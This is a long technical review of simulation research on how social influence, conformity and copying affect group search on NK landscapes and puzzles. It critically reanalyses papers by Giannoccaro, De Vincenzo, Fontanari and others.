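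Larger teams are at a greater disadvantage when the problem keeps changing. *Team Resilience in Complex and Turbulent Environments* (Giannoccaro, Massari and Carbone, 2018) compared fully informed teams of 5 and 11 members, with βJ and β′ chosen so that size made no difference on a fixed landscape. The landscape was then changed 10 or 20 times during each run. On average, the larger team scored 3 per cent lower than the smaller one when the old and new payoffs had a correlation of 0.8, and 14 per cent lower when the correlation was 0.2. The gap was widest for K = 11 with 20 large changes, where the team of five averaged 65 per cent of the maximum payoff and the team of eleven averaged 49 per cent.

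Giannoccaro and colleagues explain this by the longer time that a large team needs to reach a new agreement. They measured time by counting individual changes of opinion, which probably exaggerates the effect, because the members of a real team can reconsider in parallel. A team of eleven has 132 opinions to revise, while a team of five has 60. The landscape changed after every 10,000 opinion flips, so between landscape changes each opinion could flip 167 times on average in the small team, but only 76 times in the large one.

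### Mutual information

De Vincenzo and colleagues also asked what makes the boundary special, using a quantity called mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(x, y) = ∫∫ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] dx dy

The mutual information here is between a group's final payoff and its final consensus. Suppose half of all runs end in agreement on a good solution and the other half end in disagreement and a poor solution. We can then infer a group's payoff from whether it agreed, so the mutual information is one bit. If all runs end alike, knowing the consensus adds no information about the payoff, and the mutual information is zero.

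In the simulations, it was small almost everywhere but peaked along the boundary. The peak was strongest on the low-β′ arm, where payoff and consensus were also highest. De Vincenzo and colleagues interpret the peak as information passing from the landscape to the group, which then explores better.

Mutual information may peak at the transition for a simpler reason. Near any transition, some runs cross over and others do not, so payoff and consensus vary together. Far from the transition, all runs end in much the same way, so both vary little. Mutual information would therefore peak at the transition whatever caused the payoff to rise. It is a good way to locate the transition, but it does not measure what members have learned about the landscape. A more direct test of that learning would track how closely members' choices match contributions that their colleagues know but they do not.

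### A confident leader

The model can represent a leader as a member with a higher payoff sensitivity (β′) than the rest. The others give the leader's opinions no extra weight, but the leader is harder to talk out of a good solution. De Vincenzo and colleagues tested this in fully informed groups of seven, keeping the leader's β′ fixed and lowering that of the other six.

When the leader's confidence was β′ = 10, the group did best with the other members at about 5. If their confidence fell much further, they largely ignored the payoff and followed the leader, who explored little. When the leader was at 5, the group did best with everyone else at 5 too. Members at that level were already willing to change their minds, and making six of them less sensitive to payoff only made their search more erratic.

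These results are weaker evidence about the effect of leaders than they seem. In the group that benefited, everyone started out too confident, and six of the seven members became less so. The improvement may come entirely from those six. The paper does not isolate the leader's contribution, which would require comparing a group with a leader at 10 and six others at 5 to a group with all seven members at 5. It cautiously concludes that a highly self-confident leader is "not significantly beneficial if not detrimental".

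### How much members need to know

In the 2015 simulations, with six members and βJ = 0.5, payoff rose quickly as the knowledge level p increased from zero, then levelled off. More knowledge beyond that point mainly helped the group settle sooner. Carbone and Giannoccaro conclude that moderate knowledge is enough for very good decisions.

Simple probability explains much of this. If each of six members independently has probability p of knowing a given contribution, the chance that at least one of them knows it is 1 − (1 − p)⁶. This is 26 per cent at p = 0.05, 47 per cent at 0.1, 74 per cent at 0.2 and 98 per cent at 0.5. Above p = 0.5, extra knowledge mostly duplicates what someone in the group already knows.

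Consensus, by contrast, was high when members knew almost nothing, because they had no reason to disagree. It fell as they learned different parts of the problem and began to favor different solutions, and rose again once their knowledge overlapped. High consensus therefore doesn't necessarily mean that members share knowledge of the problem.

In the 2017 simulations, which used a more rugged landscape, members needed to know more for the group to do well. Groups of seven did nearly as well at p = 0.7 as at p = 1, but their payoff fell considerably at p = 0.3. It fell because each member estimated payoffs poorly, not because the group lacked knowledge. Even at p = 0.3, at least one of seven members knows a given contribution 92 per cent of the time. But when K = N − 1, a member who knows 30 per cent of the contributions sees payoffs that vary about 1.8 times as widely as the true ones and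 have a correlation of only about 0.55 with them, and so reacts strongly to differences that are largely illusory.

This also explains why De Vincenzo and colleagues found that the lowest point of the U shifted to a lower β′ and a higher βJ as p decreased. Members who see exaggerated differences behave as if they were more confident, so they need a lower β′ to stay open to others and stronger influence to reach agreement. In the model, people who know less should therefore trust themselves less and their colleagues more. De Vincenzo and colleagues add that groups can perform fairly well even at p = 0.3 if they adjust this way.

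### How closely the best strength follows the threshold

The claim that results are best at the threshold holds only if the threshold is the point where consensus has finished forming. The 2017 definition uses that point, so the claim is partly true by definition, because the payoff has stopped rising there. The substantive finding is that the payoff falls from its peak when influence grows stronger still. De Vincenzo found the best results in a fairly small region very close to the threshold. *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a different kind of task. Its simulated agents made simple choices from noisy observations, and their accuracy fell once they gave social information more than an intermediate weight.

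The threshold's numerical value is less dependable. The formulas 1/M and βJ ≈ 1 come from a calculation without payoffs, and members who see the same payoffs need less influence to agree. The teams that Giannoccaro and colleagues studied had a βJ of 0.5 on the divided scale, half the theoretical threshold, but still averaged about 99 per cent of the maximum payoff on the smoothest landscape when its changes were mild. Nobody can measure βJ in a real team, so a more useful guide than any formula is whether members agree on most decisions but still change their minds now and then, as the best 2015 groups did.

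Reaching the threshold also doesn't guarantee a good decision. On the high-β′ arm of the U, groups that crossed the threshold gained little because their members had already stopped exploring.

The best strength also depends on how long the group can search. Moderate influence does best in the simulations because it helps groups find good solutions sooner. Given unlimited time, a fully informed group under very strong influence would also mostly hold the best configurations, so a group with a later deadline could tolerate more pressure to agree.

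## Why strong pressure to agree stalls the search

Once a group has agreed, it can improve its solution only if a member disagrees with the rest, and strong influence makes that rare. We can use Carbone and Giannoccaro's flip-rate formula to calculate how rare it is and what happens to a member who tries. These calculations follow from the published equations but don't appear in the papers.

### Leaving a unanimous group

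Suppose six members agree on all twelve decisions, and one of them considers changing a single choice. If the change doesn't affect their payoff, they make it at a rate of 0.5 without social influence, 0.0067 at βJ = 0.5 and 0.000045 at βJ = 1.0. Doubling βJ from 0.5 to 1.0 divides the rate by 147.

A higher payoff can offset this 147-fold drop, because the rate also contains the factor exp(β′ΔV). With β′ = 10, the payoff would have to rise by ln(147)/10, or about 0.5, which is half the payoff scale. Almost no single change raises it that much. On the most rugged landscape with twelve decisions, payoffs run from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the member would have to jump from near the worst configuration to near the best.

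Extra colleagues have the same effect as extra pressure. In a unanimous group of twelve at βJ = 0.5, the rate is 0.000017, lower than in a group of six at βJ = 1.0. (On the scale of the later papers, which divide βJ by the number of contacts, group size makes no difference to this rate.)

A dissenter who leaves the consensus must then win over the others before giving in. Suppose a fully informed group of six could reach a configuration that scores 0.1 higher by changing one of its twelve decisions.

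| | βJ = 0.5 | βJ = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time until someone makes the change | 9 | 1,350 |
| Chance that the dissenter wins a convert before giving in | 64% | 8% |
| Chance that the whole group ends up following | 58% | 5% |
| Average time until the whole group has switched | 19 | 26,000 |

At βJ = 1.0 the dissenter nearly always gives in, even though every member can see that the change would benefit everyone. Doubling βJ from 0.5 to 1.0 makes departures 147 times rarer, but it makes the group's switch about 1,400 times slower, because most dissenters now return to the group's choice. If a member with no preference and no social pressure would change their mind about once a day, the group would adopt the improvement in about ten days at βJ = 0.5 and in about 35 years at βJ = 1.0.

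Under strong pressure to agree, a member whom all the others oppose changes sides at a rate close to 1 per time unit. The group can therefore reach consensus within a few time units, but it can then take thousands to revise that consensus.

Pressure to agree slows the search even more if the group has settled on a lower peak, because a member must then make two unpopular changes in a row. For example, six fully informed bicycle designers might all hold the 0.7 design (+, −, +). To reach the 0.9 design, one of them has to pass through a design that scores 0.3. Without influence, the first of the six gets there after about 12 time units on average. At βJ = 0.5 this takes about 14,000, and at βJ = 1.0 about 300 million, because the 147-fold slowdown applies to both steps. The first designer to get there would still have to persuade the other five.

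So even βJ = 0.5 is strong pressure for a group that has already agreed on the wrong bicycle. But the valleys between the bicycle designs are unusually deep. On a landscape with twelve decisions, payoffs have a standard deviation of only about 0.08, so a drop of 0.4 is very rare.

### What would happen with unlimited time

The same equations also show that these delays do not change where the group ends up in the very long run. Carbone and Giannoccaro derived the long-run probabilities by comparing the rate of each flip with the rate of its reverse. For the group as a whole, the probability of finding it in state s is proportional to

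exp(−βE(s) + 2β′ [V_1 + V_2 + … + V_M])

E is the level of conflict. For a group in which everyone talks to everyone, −βE equals βJ times the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, added up over all decisions. V_k is the payoff that member k perceives. (The published formula contains only the payoff of the member who is changing an opinion. That is enough to compare two states that differ in one member's opinion, but comparing states of the whole group requires the sum.)

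Social influence makes unanimity more likely, but it doesn't favour one unanimous state over another, because they all have the same E. Only differences in payoff do that, and a difference of 0.1 is enough to produce the odds of more than 160,000 to 1 given earlier for six fully informed members.

This number comes from the group's switch, in which six members have to make the same change one after another. At each step, the gain of 0.1 multiplies the rate of moving forward by 2.7 and divides the rate of moving back by 2.7, so it favors moving forward by a factor of 7.4. Over six steps, this gives 7.4⁶, or about 163,000. The social factors cancel out over the whole switch because members face the same pressure whether they leave the better configuration or the worse one. Strong influence therefore slows switching equally in both directions and leaves the long-run odds between the two agreed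 configurations unchanged.

Given unlimited time, strong pressure to agree should therefore not harm a fully informed group. In the bicycle example with β′ = 10, a unanimous group is, in the long run, about 26 billion times as likely to hold the 0.9 design as a particular 0.7 design. But a group that starts at 0.7 under strong influence won't reach the 0.9 design within any realistic time.

With partial knowledge, a strongly influenced group ends up favouring the configuration with the highest sum of perceived payoffs, which may not have the highest true payoff. The sum is still a fairly good guide to the true payoff. For six members with p = 0.5 on the K = 11 landscape, the correlation between the two is about 0.9, compared with about 0.7 for a single member's perception. Incomplete knowledge limits how well the group can do, but it does not explain a long-run decline in performance as βJ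 rises from 0.5 to 1.0.

This conflicts with how the papers describe their results. Carbone and Giannoccaro present the lower payoff at βJ = 1.0 as a steady-state value. But a group that has agreed on a mediocre configuration easily passes their test for ending a run, because nothing happens for long periods. The runs they plot last about 120 time units, while a unanimous group at βJ = 1.0 needs about 26,000 to adopt a single improvement worth 0.1. The lower payoffs are therefore best read as the result of an unfinished search.

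Carbone and Giannoccaro agree that strong influence slows the search. The dispute is over whether the loss would remain if the search continued, and their long-run formula implies that it would largely disappear. One could check this directly by starting some groups at the best configuration and others at random ones, then running both until their average payoffs meet. If the payoffs are still far apart when the run stops, the run has not reached a steady state.

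### Groupthink in the model

De Vincenzo and colleagues (2017) simulated much stronger influence in groups of seven fully informed members. The groups faced fifteen decisions on a completely random landscape (K = 14), with β′ set at 5 and 10. When influence was far above the consensus threshold, members agreed almost completely on choices with a very low payoff, which the researchers call groupthink.

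De Vincenzo and colleagues say this happens because members under such pressure completely overlook how their choices affect their own payoff. But the payoff factor in the formula, exp(β′ΔV), is just as large under strong influence as under weak influence. This suggests a slightly different explanation, that members have very little time to act on their payoff before the social factor locks in their choices.

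When influence is extremely strong, the members' random starting opinions quickly settle many decisions. If the seven members split 5–2 or more unevenly on a decision, nobody in the majority will leave it, and the minority soon joins. This applies to 45 per cent of decisions, or about seven out of fifteen. The rest start with a 4–3 split. A member of the four sees three colleagues on each side and so can still change sides if the payoff favours it. But these decisions also settle within a few time units, while the members still hold different configurations. On a completely random landscape, whether a change helps one member's configuration doesn't predict whether it would help another's.

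Timing alone produces groupthink in the model. Ignorance cannot be the cause, since every member knows the whole problem. De Vincenzo and colleagues mention similar backgrounds as a cause of groupthink in real groups, but that cannot be the cause here because the simulated members start with unrelated opinions. The model does not show whether committees of real people fail for the same reason.

The long-run formula applies here too, so if the simulation ran long enough, the group would leave its poor decision and spend most of its time on the best configurations. De Vincenzo and colleagues used the same kind of stopping rule as the 2015 paper, so their results show what very strong influence does within a limited time.

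### Raising influence during the search

One possible remedy for early agreement is to start with little influence and increase it later. De Vincenzo and colleagues did this in Human Group Optimization (HGO), an optimisation method they published in 2018. They modelled it on simulated annealing, in which a single searcher accepts many harmful changes at first and fewer over time.

HGO changes two settings as the search goes on. With i counting the steps,

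β′ = β′₀ log(i + 1)

βJ = the smaller of μ(i − 1) and (βJ)min

Payoff sensitivity starts low and rises more and more slowly. Influence starts at zero and rises linearly, at a rate μ that the user chooses, until it reaches a cap. The cap is the lowest point of the U-shaped boundary, which is the smallest influence at which a group can reach consensus. An earlier version, described by De Vincenzo and colleagues in 2016, capped influence at the consensus threshold instead.

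HGO therefore never applies the very strong pressure that causes groupthink. After influence reaches the cap, β′ keeps growing, so agreement counts for less and less relative to payoff. Eventually β′ is so high that, to reach consensus, a group starting from disagreement would need much more influence than the cap allows. HGO avoids this because its members reach agreement while they are still easy to persuade and become confident only afterwards.

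De Vincenzo and colleagues chose β′₀ so that members would initially accept an average harmful change with probability 0.8. This gave β′₀ values of 1.03, 0.83 and 0.72 for K = 11, 17 and 23. These values fit only if members respond to the stretched payoffs, in which differences are √27, or about 5.2, times as large as on the usual scale. At K = 11, an average harmful change lowers the stretched payoff by about 0.22, and exp(−1.03 × 0.22) ≈ 0.8.

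A logarithmic schedule is very slow because doubling β′ requires squaring the number of steps. At K = 11, β′ reaches 5 after about 130 steps and 10 after about 16,000. But as Gripon, Löwe and Vermet (2020) explain in *Some Remarks on Replicated Simulated Annealing*, annealing is sure to reach the best configuration eventually if sensitivity rises as (1/m) log(1 + Ct), where t is time, C is a constant and m is roughly the largest barrier the search may have to cross. A searcher who becomes selective faster than this may never get out of a poor region.

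De Vincenzo and colleagues state that HGO converges to the best configuration when members know everything. Under the condition Gripon and colleagues describe, this holds only if β′₀ is small enough for the landscape's largest barrier. In the bicycle example, where leaving a 0.7 design means accepting a drop of 0.4, β′₀ could be at most 2.5. Choosing β′₀ from the average harmful change does not ensure that it is small enough, because the largest barrier may be much higher than the average one. The guarantee also applies to an endless search, so it is little help in predicting how good the solution will be when a run stops.

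### How well the algorithm did

The tests covered three problems with 27 decisions (K = 11, 17 and 23) and one with 100 decisions (K = 15). The table gives the final payoffs for fully informed members, converted to the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Problem | HGO | Eleven searchers without influence | Simulated annealing | Genetic algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N = 27, K = 11 | 0.760 | 0.767 | 0.687 | 0.705 |
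| N = 27, K = 17 | 0.733 | 0.742 | 0.642 | 0.684 |
| N = 27, K = 23 | 0.717 | 0.723 | 0.626 | 0.670 |
| N = 100, K = 15 | 0.716 | 0.730 | 0.615 | 0.692 |

HGO clearly beat simulated annealing and the genetic algorithm, which creates new solutions by combining and mutating old ones. The eleven searchers without influence also beat both methods, and scored slightly higher than HGO. Simulated annealing used one searcher while HGO used eleven, so a fairer comparison would be with the best of eleven annealing runs, which is nearly what the group without influence provides. For fully informed members, the table gives no evidence that social influence improved the search.

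The genetic algorithm had 100 searchers and HGO had 11, so a shortage of searchers does not explain the genetic algorithm's lower scores. But De Vincenzo and colleagues took it from a standard software package, and a version designed for these problems might have done better. They also compared final payoffs, not the computing each method needed. HGO has to work out the consequences of every possible flip before it makes one, whereas simulated annealing tests one change at a time.

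De Vincenzo and colleagues call the scores remarkable because they are about four standard deviations above the average configuration. A random configuration has roughly a 3 in 100,000 chance of scoring higher. But 27 decisions have 134 million possible configurations, so about 4,000 of them would still be better.

The evidence for HGO therefore comes from tests with partial knowledge, where it did much better than searchers who worked alone. In the abstract of the 2018 paper, De Vincenzo and colleagues claim that it outperformed the other methods "in all cases", but their own results for fully informed members contradict this. The table compares HGO with simulated annealing and the genetic algorithm only under full knowledge. The 2016 version compares it with simulated annealing under partial knowledge, on smaller problems of 12 and 18 decisions with seven members and 50 runs per setting,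 and HGO did much better.

The team that invented the method ran all these tests, using only NK landscapes. In the introduction to the 2016 version, De Vincenzo and colleagues announced a test on the travelling salesperson problem, but they report no such test in the results. In both papers they say that more numerical tests are needed. No outside group seems to have published a test of HGO, and the university's repository lists only 16 Scopus citations of the 2018 paper.

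The comparisons also omit the most important control for the idea of raising influence over time, a group that raises β′ in the same way but keeps influence constant at a moderate level. Without it, we cannot tell whether raising βJ contributes anything.

### Independent work on searches that attract one another

Physicists have separately developed a closely related method, replicated simulated annealing, which runs several copies of a search at once and pulls their configurations towards one another, regardless of their payoffs. The copies correspond to group members under conformity. This work shows on which problems such a pull helps, although it does not test HGO.

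Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, applied the method to a perceptron, a simple neural network that sorts inputs into two classes. The search has to set each of N connection weights to +1 or −1 so that the network classifies 0.3N random patterns correctly. They compared three copies attracted to one another with three independent copies. They gradually increased both the attraction and the sensitivity to errors, much as HGO does, and tuned the settings for both versions.

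Attraction greatly reduced the number of steps needed, which grew roughly as N^1.7 with attraction and exponentially without it. For 6,401 weights, the fitted curves give about 400,000 steps with attraction and about 3 billion without. The 3 billion figure is an extrapolation, because the independent copies solved no problems of that size in a reasonable time.

Baldassi and colleagues explain this by how the solutions are arranged. Most good settings of the weights are isolated, but a few regions contain very many of them close together. Copies that stay close to one another while each searches for a low error tend to end up in such a region because it has room for all of them, whereas they can all settle on an isolated solution only by becoming identical.

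Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) report a second success in *Limits and performances of algorithms based on simulated annealing*. They tried to colour the 100,000 nodes of a network with five colours so that no two linked nodes had the same colour. They first chose a colouring and then drew only links that it allowed, so they knew that a solution existed. At an average of 17 links per node, ordinary annealing failed in all ten networks, while two attracted copies recovered the original colouring perfectly in nine. More than two copies made little difference. They kept the attraction at the same strength throughout and did not look for the best value.

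They attribute the success to the shape of the search space, which has a single wide basin around the hidden colouring and a huge number of narrow traps elsewhere. Copies that have to stay together are more likely to meet in the wide basin than in any particular trap. They warn that the advantage does not carry over to problems where the basin and the traps are about equally wide.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had met such a problem earlier, in *Monte Carlo algorithms are very effective in finding the largest independent set* (2019), where they looked for the largest set of nodes with no links between them in a random network. In networks with 20 links per node, three attracted copies and ordinary annealing both selected 19.37 per cent of the nodes. With 100 links per node, the copies selected 6.479 per cent and ordinary annealing 6.470, against a theoretical maximum of 6.74. They also tried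 changing the attraction during the search, as Baldassi and colleagues had done, but this did no better than constant attraction. This is the most direct evidence here on whether influence should rise over time, though it comes from one type of problem.

These findings help to explain why influence gave fully informed HGO groups no advantage. When K is close to N − 1, neighbouring configurations have nearly unrelated payoffs, so good solutions do not form broad regions where members can gather. At low K, good configurations are more likely to lie close together, and conformity might help even fully informed members. In 2018, De Vincenzo and colleagues tested only problems with K of 11 or more. A test at K = 2 or 3, with constant and rising influence and both groups scored by their best member, would show whether this explanation is right.

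The 2019 study also found a better way to connect searches, called parallel tempering. Each copy has its own fixed level of selectivity, and copies at neighbouring levels are regularly considered for a swap of configurations. The swap rule tends to move the better configuration to the more selective copy, while the less selective copies keep exploring. With 100 links per node, parallel tempering closed about a third of the gap between ordinary annealing and the theoretical maximum, while attraction closed about 3 per cent. Parallel tempering used 20 or more copies instead of three, so part of its lead may come from greater search effort. But its swaps depend on how good each configuration is, and conformity does not.

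## Copying the best member: when it speeds the search and when it slows it

Payoff-based copying follows good solutions rather than popular ones, and it can speed a group's search or, like conformity, slow it down. Fontanari (2014), in *Imitative learning as a connector of collective brains*, tested this on simulated agents searching for the answer to a puzzle. At best, copying cut the work needed thirtyfold compared with searching alone. But with a little more copying, or a few more agents, the group did several times worse than if its members had ignored one another.

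### The puzzle and the two moves

The puzzle is DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Each of the ten letters stands for a different digit, and the task is to find the digits that make the sum correct. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to assign the digits, and only one works: 526485 + 197485 = 723970. The cost of an assignment is the amount by which the sum misses:

cost = |ROBERT − (DONALD + GERALD)|

The solution costs 0. (Words in these puzzles may not begin with 0, so Fontanari gives assignments that break this rule a cost of 100 million.)

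Each agent holds one complete assignment of digits to letters. On its turn, with probability c, it copies the digit of one letter from the agent with the lowest cost. Otherwise it picks two letters at random and swaps their digits. It keeps the result even if the cost goes up, so an agent that never copies searches at random. Every assignment is one swap away from 45 others. Reia, Amado and Fontanari (2018), in their review *Agent-based models of collective intelligence*, counted 101 local optima besides the solution.

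In Fontanari's example of copying, the agent gives the letters A, B, D, E, G, L, N, O, R and T the digits 0, 2, 9, 4, 8, 1, 7, 6, 3 and 5, in that order. This makes the sum 967019 + 843019 = 362435, which is wrong by 1,447,603, the agent's cost. The leader has A=5, B=3, N=6, O=2, R=7 and T=0, agrees with the agent on the other four letters, and has a cost of 1,050,568. The agent picks one of the six differing letters at random, say A, and copies the leader's 5. The agent had already given 5 to T, so A and T swap digits, and the agent's cost rises to 1,448,608.

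The table gives the outcome for each letter the agent could have picked. The results for A and B come from the papers, and the others follow from the same rule.

| Letter copied | Letters that trade digits | New cost | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = 5 | A and T | 1,448,608 | +1,005 |
| T = 0 | A and T | 1,448,608 | +1,005 |
| B = 3 | B and R | 1,545,613 | +98,010 |
| N = 6 | N and O | 1,446,603 | −1,000 |
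| O = 2 | O and B | 1,443,603 | −4,000 |
| R = 7 | R and N | 1,047,563 | −400,040 |

Half of the possible copies make the agent worse off. Copying B=3 does the most damage, even though 3 is the right digit for B, because the agent has to take the 3 from R. But copying R=7 gives the agent a better assignment than the leader's. Copying one piece of a solution can therefore produce a better assignment than any the group had.

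### Thirty times better or seven times worse

Fontanari counted the turns all agents took until one found the solution, divided that total by 10!, and averaged the results over 100,000 searches. The last column converts these averages into turns per agent, which measures how long the group takes.

| Group | Copying probability | Cost of the search | Turns per agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 agents | 0 | 1.14 | 591,000 |
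| 7 agents | 0.6 | 0.041 | 21,000 |
| 20 agents | 0 | 1.14 | 207,000 |
| 20 agents | 0.5 | about 0.06 | 10,000 |
| 20 agents | 0.6 | about 8.0 | 1,450,000 |

Raising c from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a search by 20 agents take about 140 times as much computation. The 20 agents then take longer than three agents who never copy. The amount of computation also varies widely around the average of 8.0. The curve that Fontanari fitted to the slow searches suggests that nearly half of all searches belong to a group with an average of about 15.

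The best group size depends on whether work or time matters more. Seven agents at c = 0.6 need the least total work, but 20 agents at c = 0.5 finish in half the time.

At any copying rate c above zero, adding agents beyond a certain group size increases the computation the search takes. That size is six or seven agents at c = 0.6 and about 270 at c = 0.3, so a large group can do well if its members copy less often. Fontanari found the same pattern on four randomly generated puzzles and, in *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning* (2015), on five NK landscapes with N = 12 and K = 4.

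### Why a leading solution becomes a trap

To find out what goes wrong in larger groups, Fontanari measured how long the group's lowest cost stayed the same at c = 0.6. It usually changed after three to five rounds with six agents, but could stay the same for hundreds or even thousands of rounds with 17. Fontanari concluded that the larger group was following a bad leader.

Reia and colleagues explain that the group gets stuck on its leading assignment once several agents hold it, because when one agent leaves it, the others still hold it and can be copied. An agent that swaps two digits differs from its former duplicates on exactly two letters, and copying either letter reverses the whole swap. If only one agent holds the leading assignment, its next swap removes that assignment from the group, and the others can then copy someone else.

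A rough calculation from these rules, which is not in the papers, suggests why the trouble starts just above c = 0.5. Near the leading assignment, almost every swap takes an agent one step away, and every copy brings it one step back. Agents therefore tend to drift away from the leading assignment when c is below 0.5 and gather around it when c is above 0.5. At c = 0.6, each agent would hold the leading assignment about a third of the time. The chance that nobody holds it at a given moment is then (2/3)^6, or 9 per cent, in a group of six, and (2/3)^17, or 0.1 per cent, in a group of 17. These figures roughly fit the pauses that Fontanari measured.

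The papers compare this failure to groupthink, but the simulated agents do not seek agreement or respond to how many others hold a solution. They would all move towards a better assignment as soon as one of them found it. Duplicates of the leading solution matter only because they keep it available to copy. Still, as with conformity in Carbone and Giannoccaro's model, the group stays near a mediocre solution for a very long time, but not for ever.

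According to *The surprising little effectiveness of cooperative algorithms in parallel problem solving* (2019), if the members of a group change only by copying, and never at random, they soon become identical and will very probably never find the solution.

### When always copying is best

In the 2014 model, an agent that tries to copy a leader identical to itself does nothing that turn. In most later versions, it swaps two digits instead. A group whose agents always copy (c = 1) gets stuck permanently under the 2014 rule, but Reia and colleagues found that under the later rule, always copying is the best strategy for groups of fewer than five.

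With five agents, the best value of c was about 0.96, and the cost of 0.032 was the lowest for any combination of group size and copying probability. (Independent search cost 1.02 in this version, so the saving is again about thirtyfold.)

Under the later rule, agents that hold the leading assignment explore around it while the rest catch up. In a small group, all the agents are often away from the leading assignment at once, so the group doesn't stay near it for long. Large groups still get stuck there when c is high.

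How well copying works also depends on the shape of the problem. Fontanari (2016) found in *When more of the same is better* that always copying was best on a smooth landscape (K = 0), where a higher payoff is a reliable sign of being closer to the only peak.

These results suggest that moderate influence is not always best. The best c is about 0.5 for 20 agents under the 2014 rule, but it rises to 1 or nearly 1 if the group is small and duplicates keep searching, or if the landscape has a single peak. On a rugged problem, some agents must leave the leading solution and stay away long enough to find a better one. A low c makes this possible, but so do a small group and a rule that sends duplicates off to explore.

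The value of c can also be a misleading measure of influence. Under the later rule with c = 1, an agent that has caught up with the leader explores on its next turn.

### Remedies for large groups

One way to limit duplicates of a bad leader is to let fewer agents copy it. In Fontanari's 2014 simulations, each agent could copy only from a fixed set of others. In a group of 20, copying beat independent search up to c ≈ 0.57 if agents could copy from all 19 others, and up to c ≈ 0.87 if each could copy from only one. The lowest achievable search effort hardly changed. But when agents copied rarely, letting them copy from everyone worked best, and very large groups did badly no matter how few others each agent could copy from.

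On NK landscapes, limiting contact had a clearer drawback. Gomes, Reia and colleagues (2018), in *Mobility helps problem-solving systems to avoid Groupthink*, placed agents on a square and let them copy only from others within a certain distance. The landscape had N = 12, K = 4 and 50 peaks, and c was 0.5. Agents with about three neighbours each always did better than agents searching alone, but they never matched the best result of well-connected groups, which occurred with about 12 agents. The kind of contact can matter too. *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems* (2015) reports that long-range links did great harm close to the point where the search fails but had no effect otherwise.

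Gomes and colleagues then let the agents move, so that their neighbours kept changing. This helped most when agents had about 12 neighbours. A group of 53 was badly trapped if its members stood still, but did better than independent search if they took long steps. When the members of such a group stood still, the number of decisions on which two agents differed fell from six of the twelve to about three. Highly mobile agents remained almost as diverse as they were at the start.

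Moving did not always help. When agents had about three neighbours, it slowed the search because they carried poor solutions to parts of the square where there had been none. Moving was also slightly harmful on the smooth landscape. It makes no difference when everyone can already copy from everyone else.

Groups can also mix agents who copy often with agents who rarely do. Fontanari's 2016 paper compared groups in which every agent had c = 0.5 with groups in which c varied between agents but averaged 0.5. On rugged landscapes with N = 12 and K = 3, uniform groups of between 20 and 2,000 agents were easily trapped. Mixed groups avoided the traps and did slightly better than independent search. For some group sizes, mixing cut the computation needed more than tenfold. In groups large enough to risk being trapped, the agents who copied least were the most likely to find the best configuration.

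Mixed groups lost their advantage when Fontanari chose the best size for each kind of group. The best uniform group, which had roughly as many agents as there were decisions, beat the best mixed group. Mixing is therefore a useful safeguard for an organisation that can't choose its group size, but one that can would do better with a small group whose members all copy equally often.

### Sharing hints on a board

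Reia and colleagues also tested a way of sharing without a leader. Agents post hints on a public board, and each hint assigns digits to letters so that one column of the sum adds up. For example, D=1 and T=2 works in the last column, where D + D must end in T. There are 351 possible hints, but only six belong to the solution. On its turn, an agent picks a random hint from the board and rearranges its own digits to fit. If the board is empty or the agent already uses the hint, it swaps two of its digits instead.

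When the board could hold unlimited hints, it reduced the search effort from 1.02 to about 0.10. With ten agents and room for only ten hints, the effort fell to about 0.01, a third of the lowest effort achieved by copying the leader.

The unlimited board works less well because it fills up with wrong hints. According to *Reputation blackboard systems* (2017), 100 agents can post about 80 hints at the start, and the board soon shows all 351. After that, the board never changes, and each agent in effect searches alone with a 1.7 per cent chance of picking a correct hint.

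On a small board, new hints have to replace old ones, and correct hints last longer. An agent that adopts a hint may have to move up to six digits, which usually breaks any other hint it was using. But the six correct hints are compatible, so an agent can adopt one without losing another. Agents therefore hold and post correct hints more often than they would by chance. But a board can be too small. The best size was 20 hints for one agent, 7 for ten agents and 15 for a hundred.

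A single agent benefits from the board, which suggests that much of the gain comes from memory, since the agents cannot remember earlier attempts and the board stores them. The comparison with copying also favors the board somewhat, because one turn with the board can move six digits instead of two. The method also requires a solution with parts that members can check separately, such as the columns of a sum, and the bicycle design has no such parts.

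### How much of a solution to copy

Fontanari's agents copy one letter at a time, but they can still become duplicates by repeatedly copying the same leader. In many other simulations, members copy a whole solution at once. Researchers have therefore also asked how much a member should copy at a time.

Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010), in *How Much to Copy?*, simulated five firms, each with twelve interdependent practices. Each firm made the best single change available until it reached a local optimum. It then copied a fixed number of randomly chosen practices from the best-performing firm and went back to making single changes.

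With strongly interdependent practices (K = 10), the best number of practices to copy depended on the deadline. After 10 periods, firms that copied ten practices at a time did best, and firms that copied three did worse than firms that copied none. After 100 periods, firms that copied an intermediate number did best. Copying a few practices tends to lower a firm's payoff at first, because they clash with what it already does. But it also moves the firm off its current peak, and the changes that follow may lead to a higher one, whereas a firm that copies everything moves to the leader's peak and stays there.

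When practices were weakly interdependent (K = 2), copying more of them was better in the short run, although copying more than eight added little. In the long run, copying about five was best, but copying more was only slightly worse.

Csaszar and Siggelkow also gave the firms different landscapes that shared only four of their twelve contribution tables, so a practice that worked for the leader often did not suit the firm that copied it. Copying up to three randomly chosen practices still improved results in the long run, though any copying hurt them in the short run. They conclude that copying can help a firm in two ways, by mimicking a better firm and by dislodging the firm from its current peak.

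Posen, Lee and Yi reported in *The Power of Imperfect Imitation* (2013) that imperfect copying can produce better results than perfect copying. Campbell, Izquierdo and Goldstone tested this more widely in *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance* (2022), with 100 agents, 15 decisions and every value of K. At each step, an agent looked at one randomly chosen contact. If the contact's solution was better than its own, the agent copied either the whole solution or only part of it, taking each choice with probability one half. Otherwise, it tried changing one of its own choices and kept the change if it helped.

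After 2,500 steps, partial copiers had a higher average score than full copiers on every rugged landscape and in every network tested, and their lead grew with K. But they improved more slowly at first, so full copying may suit a group with a short deadline. When Campbell and colleagues varied the amount copied at K = 6, copying a single choice worked best if everyone could see everyone else, and copying a few more worked best if agents could see only two neighbours.

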